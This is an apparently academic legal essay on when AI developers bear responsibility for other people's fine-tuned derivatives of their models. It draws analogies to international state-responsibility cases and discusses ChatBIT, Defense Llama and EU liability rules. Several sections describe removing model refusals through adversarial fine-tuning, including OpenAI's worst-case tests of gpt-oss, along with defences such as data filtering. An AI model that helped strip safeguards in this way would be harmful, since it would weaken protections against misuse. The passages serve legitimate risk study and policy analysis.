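OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is now winding down, is an example of arrangement 3. The customer decides what the model is for and supplies the training examples. OpenAI provides the computing, runs the safety checks, and can block the finished model or revoke the customer's access.

By analogy, the computing and the base model count as support, which is the first element of overall control. The checks do not meet the second element, a role in planning, because they only let OpenAI stop a customer's work. A customs officer who can inspect and impound a ship's cargo is not a partner in the merchant's business. When OpenAI blocks a model that gives instructions for self-harm, it rules out one outcome and leaves the customer to choose among the rest.

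If a host's staff met a customer every month to decide which tasks to train next, supplied data for those tasks and scheduled the releases, the host would be helping to plan the project. The analogy with overall control would then be fairly close, even if the customer paid for everything.

Safety advice is harder to classify. If a model fails its tests and the host explains which training examples to remove, the host has influenced the customer's data. I would not call that planning, because it only narrows what the customer may do, but a cautious lawyer might. The consequences would be worse for the host than under effective control, because a host with overall control would answer for everything done within the project, including things it had forbidden. A company guided by Tadić might therefore run automatic tests and never speak to its customers, which would make its service less safe.

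The type of customer matters too. The ICTY judges were thinking of armed units, and sometimes wrote as if only military organisation counted. Their reasoning about hierarchy still applies fairly well to a company, where managers give instructions and employees normally follow them. An individual customer, such as a student, has no such hierarchy, so the student's harmful act would count as the host's only if the host instructed the student to do it or endorsed it later.

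The European Court's territorial test should not be applied directly to a host, even though it seems to fit a host better than Tadić does. A host controls its servers much as Turkey controlled northern Cyprus, and Turkey was responsible without any proof that it directed particular policies. The same test would make a host responsible for every derivative on its machines. But control over territory matters in human rights law because the state already owes treaty duties to the people within its jurisdiction, and a host owes no such general duty to everyone a customer's model might affect. Its power over the servers is still a good reason for the law to give it some duties, such as switching off a derivative that it knows is being used for fraud. A host that failed to do so would be responsible for its own inaction, while the fraud would still be attributed to the customer.

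### The supported partner

The supported partner (arrangement 4) is the closest match for overall control. A grant or free computing power is only support, like the weapons that friendly governments sent to liberation movements. But in OpenAI's custom models programme, the company's researchers took part in the training. Whether this amounts to overall control depends on what the researchers helped to decide. If they chose the training method while the customer chose the purpose, the data and the users, they planned only one part of the work. The case for control is much stronger if they also helped to set the project's goals and timetable.

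A partner can have aims of its own and still be under overall control. In 2000 a United Nations working group considered whether Israel was responsible for detention at Al-Khiam, a prison in southern Lebanon run by an allied militia. As Cassese describes the evidence, Israel had financed the militia's weapons and sometimes trained its soldiers. Israeli security personnel met the prison's interrogators several times a year, and the two forces coordinated their routine activity. Israel said the militia used its own judgement in military matters, but the working group concluded that it was acting on behalf of the Israeli army. A developer could have a similar relationship with a partner if it paid for the computing, trained the staff, held regular meetings and agreed a shared schedule.

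Suppose a developer lends six engineers to a hospital group that is building a model to sort emergency patients. The developer also has a seat on the committee that plans each quarter's work. A hospital manager then secretly trains the model on patient records that the hospital had promised not to use. Under the effective control test, this is the hospital's act alone because the developer did not direct it, but under the overall control test it is also the developer's act.

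The International Court's objection seems strong here. The developer didn't choose the records or know about them, and the manager hid them from the committee. Attribution would be easier to defend if the committee had set a deadline that the team could meet only with more data and then asked no questions about where the data came from. The breach would then have resulted from a plan that the developer helped to make. The overall control test treats both cases the same, which is its main weakness when applied to joint projects.

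Which group the developer controls also matters. The hospital group may have 5,000 employees, of whom 12 work on the model. Helping to plan the work of those 12 does not give the developer overall control of the hospitals, so a surgeon's unrelated mistake is not the developer's act. The later users of the finished model are not members of the team either. If one of them uses it to sell medical data, the developer's place on the committee does not make the sale the developer's act.

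### Whether scattered modifiers can form an organised group

Thousands of people may fine-tune the same open model, copy one another's methods and post their results on the same sites. Developers often call these people a "community", but most of them have no leader, no duty to follow anyone's rules and no knowledge of what the others are doing. A developer therefore can't control them as a group, because there is nobody through whom it could do so. A shared download page doesn't change this, and neither does a common licence, since each person accepts the licence separately.

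A common cause is not enough to make people an organised group. The revolutionaries in Short had weapons and an admired leader, but the ICTY did not regard them as organised. Cassese wanted to apply overall control to terrorist groups that work in small, secretive cells, because it is almost impossible to prove who ordered each attack. But he still required the state to help coordinate or plan the group's actions. A claimant dealing with anonymous modifiers would likewise need evidence that the developer helped coordinate or plan what they did. That evidence could be indirect because the modifiers are secretive, but their secrecy alone would not be enough.

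Some groups of modifiers are better organised. An open-source project may have maintainers who assign work, accept or reject each change and decide when to release new versions. If the original developer paid those maintainers and helped plan their work, it could have overall control of the project. The developer would still have no control over someone who copied the project's code and built a different version alone.

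The stricter rule applies to everyone else, and general encouragement does not satisfy it. When Meta invites people to fine-tune Llama for new languages, it does not direct a particular harmful derivative, just as Khomeini's speeches did not direct the men who told Short to leave. A developer could still give specific instructions to people who have never met, for example by offering a prize for the version of its model that refused the fewest requests for malware. The entrants would not be an organised group, but by analogy each entrant's removal of those refusals would be the developer's own act, because the developer had specifically asked for it.

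## The Tehran hostages (1980) and two military versions of Llama: endorsement after the fact

Tests of control depend on what a state or developer did before or during the harmful conduct. But a developer may have nothing to do with a derivative until someone else has finished it, and then praise, promote or sell it (arrangement 6). International law has a separate rule for states that adopt private conduct as their own afterwards. The leading case arose from the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran.

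### How the seizure became an act of Iran

In October 1979 the United States told Iran that it would admit the deposed shah and asked for assurances that its embassy would be safe, which Iran's foreign minister gave. On November 1 Iranian security forces protected the embassy while about 5,000 demonstrators marched outside. Three days later several hundred armed militants broke into the compound and took everyone inside hostage. The attack lasted about three hours. American diplomats called repeatedly for help, but the Iranian guards had disappeared and no forces came in time.

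The International Court of Justice (1980) divided the events into two phases. It treated the first, the attack on the embassy, as a private act. The attack would have been Iran's own act only if a competent state body had charged the militants with that specific operation, and the evidence did not establish this. On November 1 Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's religious leader, had urged students to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, and a spokesman for the militants later cited that message. The judges thought it too general to authorise the seizure of an embassy, especially since the militants claimed the plan as their own. Khomeini reportedly telephoned his congratulations on the evening of the attack, but the judges found that this did not change the fact that the militants had acted independently.

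Iran was still responsible for failing to protect the embassy, because it knew its duty, knew the embassy was in danger, and had the means to act. In February 1979, Revolutionary Guards had quickly freed the same embassy from other attackers.

In the second phase, Iran's leaders took over the occupation. On November 5 the foreign minister announced that it "enjoys the endorsement and support of the government". Khomeini refused to tell the militants to leave, although the next day he ordered a different group out of an Iraqi consulate and that occupation ended. On November 17 he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would remain as they were until the United States handed over the shah for trial and returned his property. He made an exception for women and black hostages who had not spied, and 13 people went free. The Court held that the leaders' approval, together with their decision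 to continue the occupation, had made it an act of the state and made the militants agents of the state.

Iranian officials had praised the militants from the start. With the decree, Iran also began to use the hostages for its own purpose and to decide who could leave and on what terms.

### Acknowledgment and adoption

Article 11 of the 2001 Articles states the general rule that private conduct becomes the state's own when the state "acknowledges and adopts" it, but only "to the extent that" it does so. The International Law Commission explains that the state must meet both conditions, by identifying the conduct and making it its own. It can do so in words or through its behaviour, but the acknowledgement and adoption must be clear and unequivocal.

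A state does not adopt conduct merely by admitting that it happened or by approving of it. The Commission points out that governments often approve of other people's conduct in international disputes without assuming responsibility for it. Approval isn't necessary either, since a state can adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regrets, as long as it clearly intends to accept responsibility. By analogy, a chief executive who says of a harmful derivative of the company's model, "This was our doing and we will pay for it", comes closer to adoption than one who calls the derivative brilliant.

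A European case shows that a state can endorse a crime and reward the criminal without becoming responsible for the crime. In 2004 an Azerbaijani army officer murdered an Armenian officer during a NATO language course in Budapest and tried to kill another. A Hungarian court sentenced him to life in prison. Eight years later Hungary sent him home to serve the rest of his sentence, but Azerbaijan pardoned him, promoted him, and gave him a flat and back pay for his time in prison. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that Azerbaijan had approved and endorsed the murder, but held by six votes to one that it was not responsible for the killing. The majority thought the government might have been making up for what it considered an unfair trial, rather than declaring that the state itself had killed the man. The court did find Azerbaijan responsible for freeing him, because that was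 the government's own act.

*Makuchyan and Minasyan v. Azerbaijan and Hungary* (2021), a case note that Milanović co-wrote, calls this the most important application of Article 11 since the Tehran judgment. It acknowledges the criticism that the Commission set the bar too high, but defends the distinction as common sense, since people approve of many things without taking responsibility for them. The critics have a point, because a promotion and eight years' pay reward a killer more concretely than any speech. But the reward was a separate wrong with its own remedy, and the court could condemn the reward without pretending that Azerbaijan had planned the murder.

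The same distinction applies to developers. A company that announces a prize in advance for removing a model's refusals is requesting that work. If it instead gives an award to someone who has already removed them, it only approves of work it never requested. The award may be reckless, but it does not make the company the author of the modified model.

The adopted act must still break an obligation, and under Article 11 that obligation must be the adopting state's own. So a developer may breach a duty by adopting a derivative that a hobbyist built lawfully, for example if the developer has promised a regulator to test every model it releases.

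### When responsibility begins

In the Tehran case, the occupation became Iran's act through its leaders' approval and the November decree, while the original attack remained a private act. The Court did not have to decide whether adoption could apply retroactively from November 4, because Iran was already responsible for failing to act that day. The Commission thinks there is good reason to backdate an adoption if it is unequivocal and unqualified.

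The Commission's example is the Lighthouses arbitration of 1956. Crete, then an autonomous territory of the Ottoman Empire, began to breach a concession agreement. Greece later acquired the island, endorsed the breach and continued it. The tribunal held Greece liable for the breach that Crete had started. The Commission supports backdating because otherwise there may be a gap in responsibility for what is really one continuing act.

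Suppose a modifier publishes a medical derivative in March, a user follows its advice in April and takes a dangerous dose, and the original developer releases the model as its own product in June. If adoption applies only from June onwards, the April victim has a claim against the modifier alone, as far as attribution goes. The case for backdating the adoption is fairly strong if the developer takes over the whole project unchanged. It is weaker if the developer first corrects the dosage error, because it has then adopted only the corrected model. Automatic backdating would also discourage developers from taking over flawed derivatives to repair them. The words "to the extent that" in Article 11 leave room for a developer to accept responsibility for a project from the time of adoption, but not for what happened before.

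### ChatBIT and Defense Llama

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B fine-tuned on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Six Chinese researchers built it and described it in a June 2024 paper. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. ChatBIT was meant to process intelligence and help with operational decisions, and the researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command. They did not say whether the army was using it. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, doubted that so little data could have added much.

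Meta's terms prohibited military use of Llama. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

A few days after their report, on November 4, 2024, Meta made Llama available to American defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He said that one of Meta's partners, Scale AI, which prepares data and builds AI systems for government, was fine-tuning Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

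Scale AI presented the resulting model, Defense Llama, on the same day. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), the company had spent the previous year adapting Llama 3. Ordinary models kept refusing questions about warfare, and Scale AI's Dan Tadross said that if a model recommends a diplomatic solution during an exercise, the officer using it will slam the laptop shut. His team therefore used military doctrine, humanitarian law and Pentagon policy to train the model to refuse less. In a demonstration, it discussed how to choose a munition that would destroy a hardened building with little damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama runs only in controlled government environments.

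In both projects, an outside organisation fine-tuned open weights for military planning on computers that Meta did not control. Fortune (2024) observed that the Chinese researchers had done roughly what Meta was now letting American contractors do, but without permission.

ChatBIT is the easy case under Article 11. Meta neither claimed nor welcomed the work, so by analogy the fine-tuning remains the researchers' own act.

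Defense Llama is a harder case. Meta certainly acknowledged the project, since Clegg described it in public. Scale AI's launch announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), quotes Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner, as being "excited to partner with companies like Scale AI". But Clegg described the fine-tuning as Scale AI's work, and Wehner used "our" to refer to the underlying Llama models. A developer can say that it made the base model without claiming what someone else built on it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, regard every output of a modified model as a joint product of the developer and the modifier. If acknowledging its contribution amounted to adoption, a developer would adopt every derivative just by describing the technology accurately.

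In the same announcement, Scale AI attributes Defense Llama to "a collaboration among Meta, Scale AI, and defense experts". This is the strongest evidence that Meta adopted the model, but one company cannot adopt conduct on another's behalf. Wehner, who is quoted alongside, neither contradicts the claim nor clearly repeats it. Meta strongly endorsed Defense Llama but, on this evidence, did not adopt it.

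If Meta's engineers had helped to plan the fine-tuning, a claimant could rely on the tests of control and might not need to show adoption. A later statement can also settle doubts about earlier involvement. The Commission's example is the capture of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, whom a group of Israelis seized in Buenos Aires in 1960 and took to Israel for trial. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that the government was involved. If Israel had openly claimed the capture, nobody would have needed to prove who gave the orders. An announcement from Meta that it had built Defense Llama with Scale AI would have had a similar effect.

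Meta gave its permission after the project had been running for about a year. Its public terms had barred military use during that time, so the company had presumably agreed to the work privately. Still, permission does not amount to adoption, whenever it is given. Allowing someone to modify a model has consequences under the EU's product liability rules, but under Article 11 the work is still attributed to the modifier. Meta's later decision to offer Llama to allied governments as well, which MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies* describes, does not amount to adoption either.

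### What a disavowal is worth

Meta would not have adopted ChatBIT even if Montgomery had declined to comment instead of disavowing it, because silence is not a clear and unequivocal claim to someone else's work. A disavowal matters more when the developer's behaviour is ambiguous, for instance if it has listed a derivative beside its own models or shared a stage with the modifier. The disavowal can then stop a claimant from inferring adoption, as long as the developer's later behaviour is consistent with it.

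Whether a developer is consistent depends on what it can do. Khomeini's refusal to order the militants out of the American embassy was significant because he could have done so, as events at the Iraqi consulate showed. A host that condemns a derivative but keeps running it for paying customers could also stop, so its condemnation is hard to take seriously. Even then, the better accusation is probably that the host broke a duty to act, as Iran did on the first day.

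Meta has no such choice about ChatBIT. It cannot recall the weights, so the model's continued existence does not suggest that Meta wants it, and Montgomery's statement is easy to believe. The statement also has little practical effect for the same reason. Meta could end the researchers' licence or ask websites to remove copies, but neither step is likely to hinder an army research institute. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) argues that international forums on AI have paid too little attention to military uses of open models, which leaves much of the problem to developers' own terms.

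A disavowal also cannot change what the developer did earlier. If Meta had breached a duty by releasing Llama 2 with the safeguards it had, Montgomery could not have undone that breach in an interview.

Article 11 has no rule on withdrawing an adoption. It would be sensible to end a developer's responsibility for new acts once it takes its name off a derivative and stops distributing it. The developer should remain responsible for acts committed while it presented the model as its own, since otherwise it could wait for the first lawsuit and then escape all responsibility by disowning the model.

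### From a repost to the developer's own name

Public endorsements of a derivative range from complimenting it to taking it over completely. A developer that reposts a modifier's announcement with brief praise has only approved of the derivative, much as Khomeini did on the telephone, even if the post brings it thousands of new users. A user who is harmed may have a complaint about the recommendation itself, especially if the developer had never tested the derivative.

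A developer whose official catalogue lists every derivative it can find, and names who modified each one, does little more than acknowledge that they exist. If it instead picks out a few, tests them and sells access to them, it has made their distribution part of its own business. By analogy, it has adopted the distribution but not the fine-tuning, which the catalogue still credits to someone else. This kind of partial adoption fits Article 11 well.

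At a joint launch, the wording usually decides whether the developer has adopted the work. "Our partner built this on our model" credits the partner, while "We built this together", in the developer's own announcement, would be fairly clear adoption, at least of the developer's share of the work. Defense Llama falls between the two, because Scale AI, rather than Meta, spoke of a collaboration. Some readers saw no difference, and the trade site Maginative headlined its report *Scale AI and Meta Introduce Defense Llama*.

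A developer endorses a derivative most clearly by releasing it under its own name, as the next version of its model. It then adopts both the fine-tuning and the release, but not what users later do with the model.

### The EU's naming rules

Under Article 11, a state is responsible for conduct it accepted as its own. A customer who buys an AI product cannot easily find out what a company privately accepted, so the customer goes by the name on the product. EU law gives that name legal effect in two places.

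The first is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, on liability for defective products, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Under Article 4(10)(b), manufacturers include anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name, trademark or other distinguishing feature on it. A developer that sells a medical version of its model that a stranger fine-tuned as its own health assistant would therefore be liable if a defect in it injured someone. The victim would not have to prove that the developer knew of the defect or meant to accept responsibility for it.

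The product's actual maker can also be liable, and the victim can then claim the full amount from either. No contract between the two companies can reduce what they owe the victim. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives away a derivative may escape liability while the company that later sells it does not.

The second rule, Article 25 of the EU AI Act, concerns regulatory duties, not compensation. Anyone who puts their name or trademark on a high-risk AI system already on the market becomes its provider, the party with the main duties under the Act. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and education. The original provider no longer has those duties but must cooperate and supply the necessary information. If a developer rebranded a small firm's recruitment system, the developer would replace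 the firm as provider. Unlike the directive, the Act lets the companies allocate the duties differently by contract.

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026, kept the naming rule but postponed the high-risk obligations attached to it, which will now start to apply in December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this postponement the most consequential change. The Act excludes systems made solely for military purposes, so it would not cover a rebranded Defense Llama.

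Both rules are easier to satisfy than Article 11, because they require only a label, not a clear acceptance of responsibility. They are also narrower, because a company that puts its name on a product takes on duties or liability for that product, whereas a state that adopts private conduct can become responsible for any kind of wrong. Neither rule seems to cover people harmed before the company added its name, though an unqualified adoption might.

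The directive's wording does not clearly settle whether Meta puts its brand on a modified Llama 4 by requiring the model's name to begin with "Llama". If a stranger sells a product called Llama Recruiter, the stranger has chosen to sell it, and most buyers would probably take "Llama" to mean the underlying model. But Meta insisted on the name, so a claimant could argue that it was branding the product through its licensees. The argument would be stronger if the seller's own name were hard to find. Scale AI's product page *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* uses safer wording. It calls the product "Defense LLM" and mentions Meta only as the maker of the underlying model.

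## Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): knowing help and failure to prevent

A developer that neither directed a modifier nor adopted the result may still have helped with the harm or failed to stop it. The International Court of Justice examined both possibilities in Bosnia's case against Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. In July 1995 the Bosnian Serb army captured this Muslim enclave in eastern Bosnia and killed thousands of its men and boys. The government in Belgrade, which then ruled Serbia and Montenegro, had financed and supplied that army for years. The court held that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but had broken a separate duty to prevent it.

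After rejecting the overall control test, the Court looked for evidence that Serbia had ordered, directed or effectively controlled the massacres themselves, but found none. Members of the army's main staff had decided to kill the men, and everything indicated that they had done so without instructions from Serbia. Serbia had not adopted the killings as its own afterwards either, so the Court did not treat them as Serbia's acts.

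### What counts as aid or assistance

The Genocide Convention also forbids complicity in genocide, which the Court took to include supplying the means for the crime. It judged complicity by comparison with Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, which covers only aid or assistance between states. Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. Serbia had helped an armed group rather than a state, but the Court saw no difference of substance.

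According to the International Law Commission, the help has to contribute significantly to the act but does not have to be indispensable. The helper is responsible only for its own help, and if the act would clearly have happened anyway, the helper does not have to compensate the victim for the act itself.

The main act must also be wrongful. In April 1986 American aircraft, some of them flying from British bases, bombed Libya, and Libya said Britain shared responsibility. Britain replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. If that was right, lending the bases was lawful too.

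The text of Article 16 mentions only the helper's knowledge, but the Commission's own commentary adds that the helper must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. The difference matters for anyone who helps for money. Suppose a company hosts a customer's fine-tuned model, learns that the customer is using it to write fake messages from banks, and keeps running it because the customer pays well. This is knowing help under the text alone, but under the commentary the company could answer that it intended only to earn the fee.

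The Commission reasons that a state giving aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it. But the knowledge requirement already protects a state that was unaware of the misuse. The text seems the better rule for companies, since they seldom want the harm for its own sake.

The Court did not settle the point. It also left open whether an accomplice must share the killers' aim of destroying a group, because Bosnia could not prove even that Serbia knew of this aim in time. The judges had little doubt that the killers used resources from Belgrade. But the army's commanders decided to kill the men only shortly before they began, and carried out most of the killing between about July 13 and July 16. Nobody conclusively showed that Belgrade learned of the decision when the commanders made it, so Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had supplied the army while clearly aware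 that genocide was about to happen or was under way.

Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, argues that the effective control test lets sponsors escape direct responsibility by keeping their distance from armed groups. Eatwell would address this with a rule on complicity instead of the overall control test. The proposal suits AI developers fairly well, because a claimant would not have to claim that the developer ran the modifier's project. But complicity is hard to prove when the court requires knowledge of the particular crime, as it did for Srebrenica.

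### When a developer is a knowing helper

A base model nearly always contributes significantly to what a derivative does, so most cases would depend on what the developer knew. Anyone who publishes a capable model's weights can expect that somebody will misuse them. By analogy with Srebrenica, this general expectation is not enough, so a developer would almost never be the accomplice of a stranger (arrangement 1).

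Help given after a developer learns of the harm is different, because the Court looked at aid that a state supplied once it was aware of the crime. If a developer learns that a group has turned its open model into a tool for fraud, and then gives that group early access to the next version, the early access is knowing help even though the original release was not. A host is more exposed to responsibility than a developer of open weights, because it helps the customer again every time it runs the model.

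The requirement that the act also be wrongful if the helper did it would rarely protect a developer, since laws against fraud or threats bind everyone. It could protect the developer when only the modifier had made a promise, such as a hospital that trains the model on records it had promised its patients not to use.

### The duty to prevent

Article I of the Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide. The Court treated this as a separate duty that differs from complicity in two ways. Complicity requires an act of help, while a state can breach the duty to prevent by doing nothing. Complicity also requires knowledge that genocide is coming or under way, while the duty to prevent begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

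From then on, the state must use all means reasonably available to it. How much this requires depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people who may commit the crime. The Court said this capacity depends partly on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with those people, and that a state may act only within the limits of international law. The duty is to try, so a state that tries properly and fails has not broken it. A state that did not try cannot defend itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

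Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state did. In 1993 the Court had also ordered it to ensure that armed units it supported or could influence did not commit genocide. On July 14, 1995, Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, told President Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to let aid agencies reach the people of Srebrenica. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević had admitted warning the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this", which Milošević denied. Serbia claimed that it had been powerless, but this did not fit its known influence. The Court concluded that the serious risk of genocide must have been clear to Belgrade, even if genocide was not certain, and that Serbia had not shown that it took any step to prevent it.

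A state can therefore breach a duty to prevent by failing to use its power, even though unused power can weigh against attribution. In the Brown case, decided after the Boer War, a tribunal refused to hold Britain responsible for a wrong committed by the South African Republic, over which Britain had claimed a kind of overlordship, partly because there was no evidence that Britain had ever interfered in the republic's internal administration.

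Bosnia won no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide. The judges could award compensation only if they were sufficiently certain that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty, and they were not. They ruled that a formal declaration of the breach was appropriate reparation. Serbia was therefore spared from paying compensation because the genocide might have happened anyway, but its failure was not excused.

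### Applying the duty before release

The Court said that its account of the duty to prevent applied only to the Genocide Convention, and that other treaties may require more or less. AI developers have no general duty to prevent harm done by other people's derivatives of their models, but where a statute or negligence law imposes a specific duty, the judgment can suggest how to decide whether a developer has met it.

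Serbia still had influence when it learned of the danger, but a developer of open weights has lost most of its own by the time a particular fine-tuned version appears. The duty to prevent harm would therefore have to begin before release, when the developer knows or should know what people are likely to do with the model.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have published "uncensored" versions of many existing open models, so a developer should expect the same to happen to its own. The severity of the risk depends on what the model can do without its refusals, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. They recommend judging an open model by what a well-resourced modifier could get out of it, instead of by how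 it behaves at release.

Under the Court's rule, a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if someone commits genocide. By analogy, a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model would not be responsible on this ground if nobody misused it. A regulator might want a stricter rule so that it could act against a careless release before anyone is harmed.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

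Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out what a modifier could do with it. They fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They were imitating an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

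One altered version refused close to 0% of unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The altered model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it was roughly equal to o3 and about three to five points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1-0528. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Every model tested, including o3, scored 0% on attacks against simulated computer networks unless it received hints.

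OpenAI compared these results with its "High" capability level, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company had already judged o3 to be below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either field, even after this fine-tuning.

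Wallace and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their tests. Their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They also did not try to restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. But they did not give rival open models the same treatment, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The results also come from a 2025 model and may not hold for stronger open models.

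By the standards of the 2007 judgment, the tests are good evidence that OpenAI looked for a serious risk in two fields and acted on what it found. They did not cover ordinary fraud, harassment or sexual imagery, and a developer could hardly say that it had no reason to expect those harms just because it had tested for bioweapons.

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI's whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Someone suing a developer that skipped these tests could cite OpenAI's as proof that they are possible. The developer could reply that one company's practice is not yet a standard. That reply will weaken if more developers publish such tests, and it is not strong even now for a company with resources like OpenAI's.

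### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it does not make the model safer. Refusals are a weak safeguard in open-weight models because the underlying knowledge is still in the model, so researchers have tried to prevent models from acquiring it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary data. For others, the researchers first removed documents related to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms and, in some versions, a second program that checked the documents the list had caught. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

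The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but much worse on questions about the removed subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed, in up to 10,000 training steps, and the models substantially resisted relearning it throughout. That was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

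The experiment has limits. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with multiple-choice questions. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, and none of the defences withstood the strongest combined attack. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. They think good data may be harder for an attacker to obtain, since the research datasets and tests the study relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

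Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. To help with a virus, a model needs precise facts that come from a small part of its training data, but it needs no such facts to insult someone. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably protect another team's models from fine-tuning. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites earlier findings that removing undesirable content can even make it harder to get a model to refuse properly on that subject. So a developer accused over a derivative that writes abuse could reasonably say that filtering was not the right precaution.

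OpenAI filtered harmful material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, and found no sign that the reduction had lowered gpt-oss's performance in biology. A court that asked only whether a developer had filtered its data would give OpenAI and O'Brien's team the same credit. A better question is whether the developer checked whether the filter had worked, as both did.

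Safeguards added after training have improved, but they started out weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods for making a trained model forget something resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Some researchers are now trying to combine the durability of filtering with more flexibility. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that an imperfect filter must either let some dangerous text through or throw away useful text. Its method directs dangerous knowledge into a chosen part of the network during training, so the developer can erase that part afterwards. Even unlabelled dangerous examples mostly changed the chosen part.

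*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds a model with removable modules, so that one training run produces several versions with different abilities. Removing a module withstood malicious fine-tuning better than making the model forget after training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Before publishing the model, the developer removes the experts that hold hazardous knowledge, and keeps the full version for authorised users. Tse and colleagues caution that researchers have so far shown that withholding modules works only at small scale.

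At present a developer can say that it could not remove dangerous knowledge from a model without also losing useful knowledge. That claim will be harder to defend if these methods work on large models. A developer that has both a full version and one without the dangerous knowledge, and publishes the full one, will have to explain that choice. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains uncertain how well safeguards for open models work against real attackers. A developer that used the best available method should not be in breach merely because a skilled attacker later defeated it.

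### What remains possible after release

A host is in much the same position as Serbia was in July 1995, because it still has influence when it learns of the danger. If it has a duty to prevent fraud and good reason to suspect a customer's model, it must investigate, and it must act if the evidence holds up, without waiting for certainty. It could not defend itself by saying that the customer would have moved to another company.

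If an open model turns out to be too dangerous, Tse and colleagues expect the response to come from the wider group of companies and people who distribute and use it. The developer can still check public sites for derivatives, watch for abuse of comparable hosted models, and warn others about incidents. If it finds a derivative made for fraud, it can ask the site to remove it.

Such a request may achieve little if people have already copied the model. Under the Court's reasoning, the developer should still make it, especially when doing so takes almost no effort. A developer that says it is powerless should be able to show this for each step it did not take. The duty extends only to reasonably available means, so the developer would not have to search the whole internet.

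Suppose the developer ignores a clear warning, and the derivative's users then cheat 200 people. The developer may have breached its duty, but each victim would still have to show that the breach caused their loss. Under the Court's demanding standard, the victim would probably have to show that the fraudsters would not have used another copy or another model. Ordinary civil courts often require proof only that this is more likely than not, which makes compensation easier to win, but victims must still prove causation.

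### Whether such a duty would end open release

Open developers can object that keeping the weights private is the only precaution certain to prevent harmful derivatives, and that every developer can take it. If the duty requires all available means, a court could say after any serious harm that the developer should not have released the model. No company could then publish weights without risking liability, and the public would lose the research, competition and local uses that open models make possible.

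The reply is that the duty requires only reasonable efforts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar view of developers committed to open release. It treats care over safeguards as part of openness, but acknowledges that many of the technical methods are still at an early stage. Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organisations publishes open models, would allow full release where the risk remains broadly acceptable even if the model is maliciously fine-tuned. They recommend staged or restricted release for an intermediate group of models, and would suspend release only for the most dangerous.

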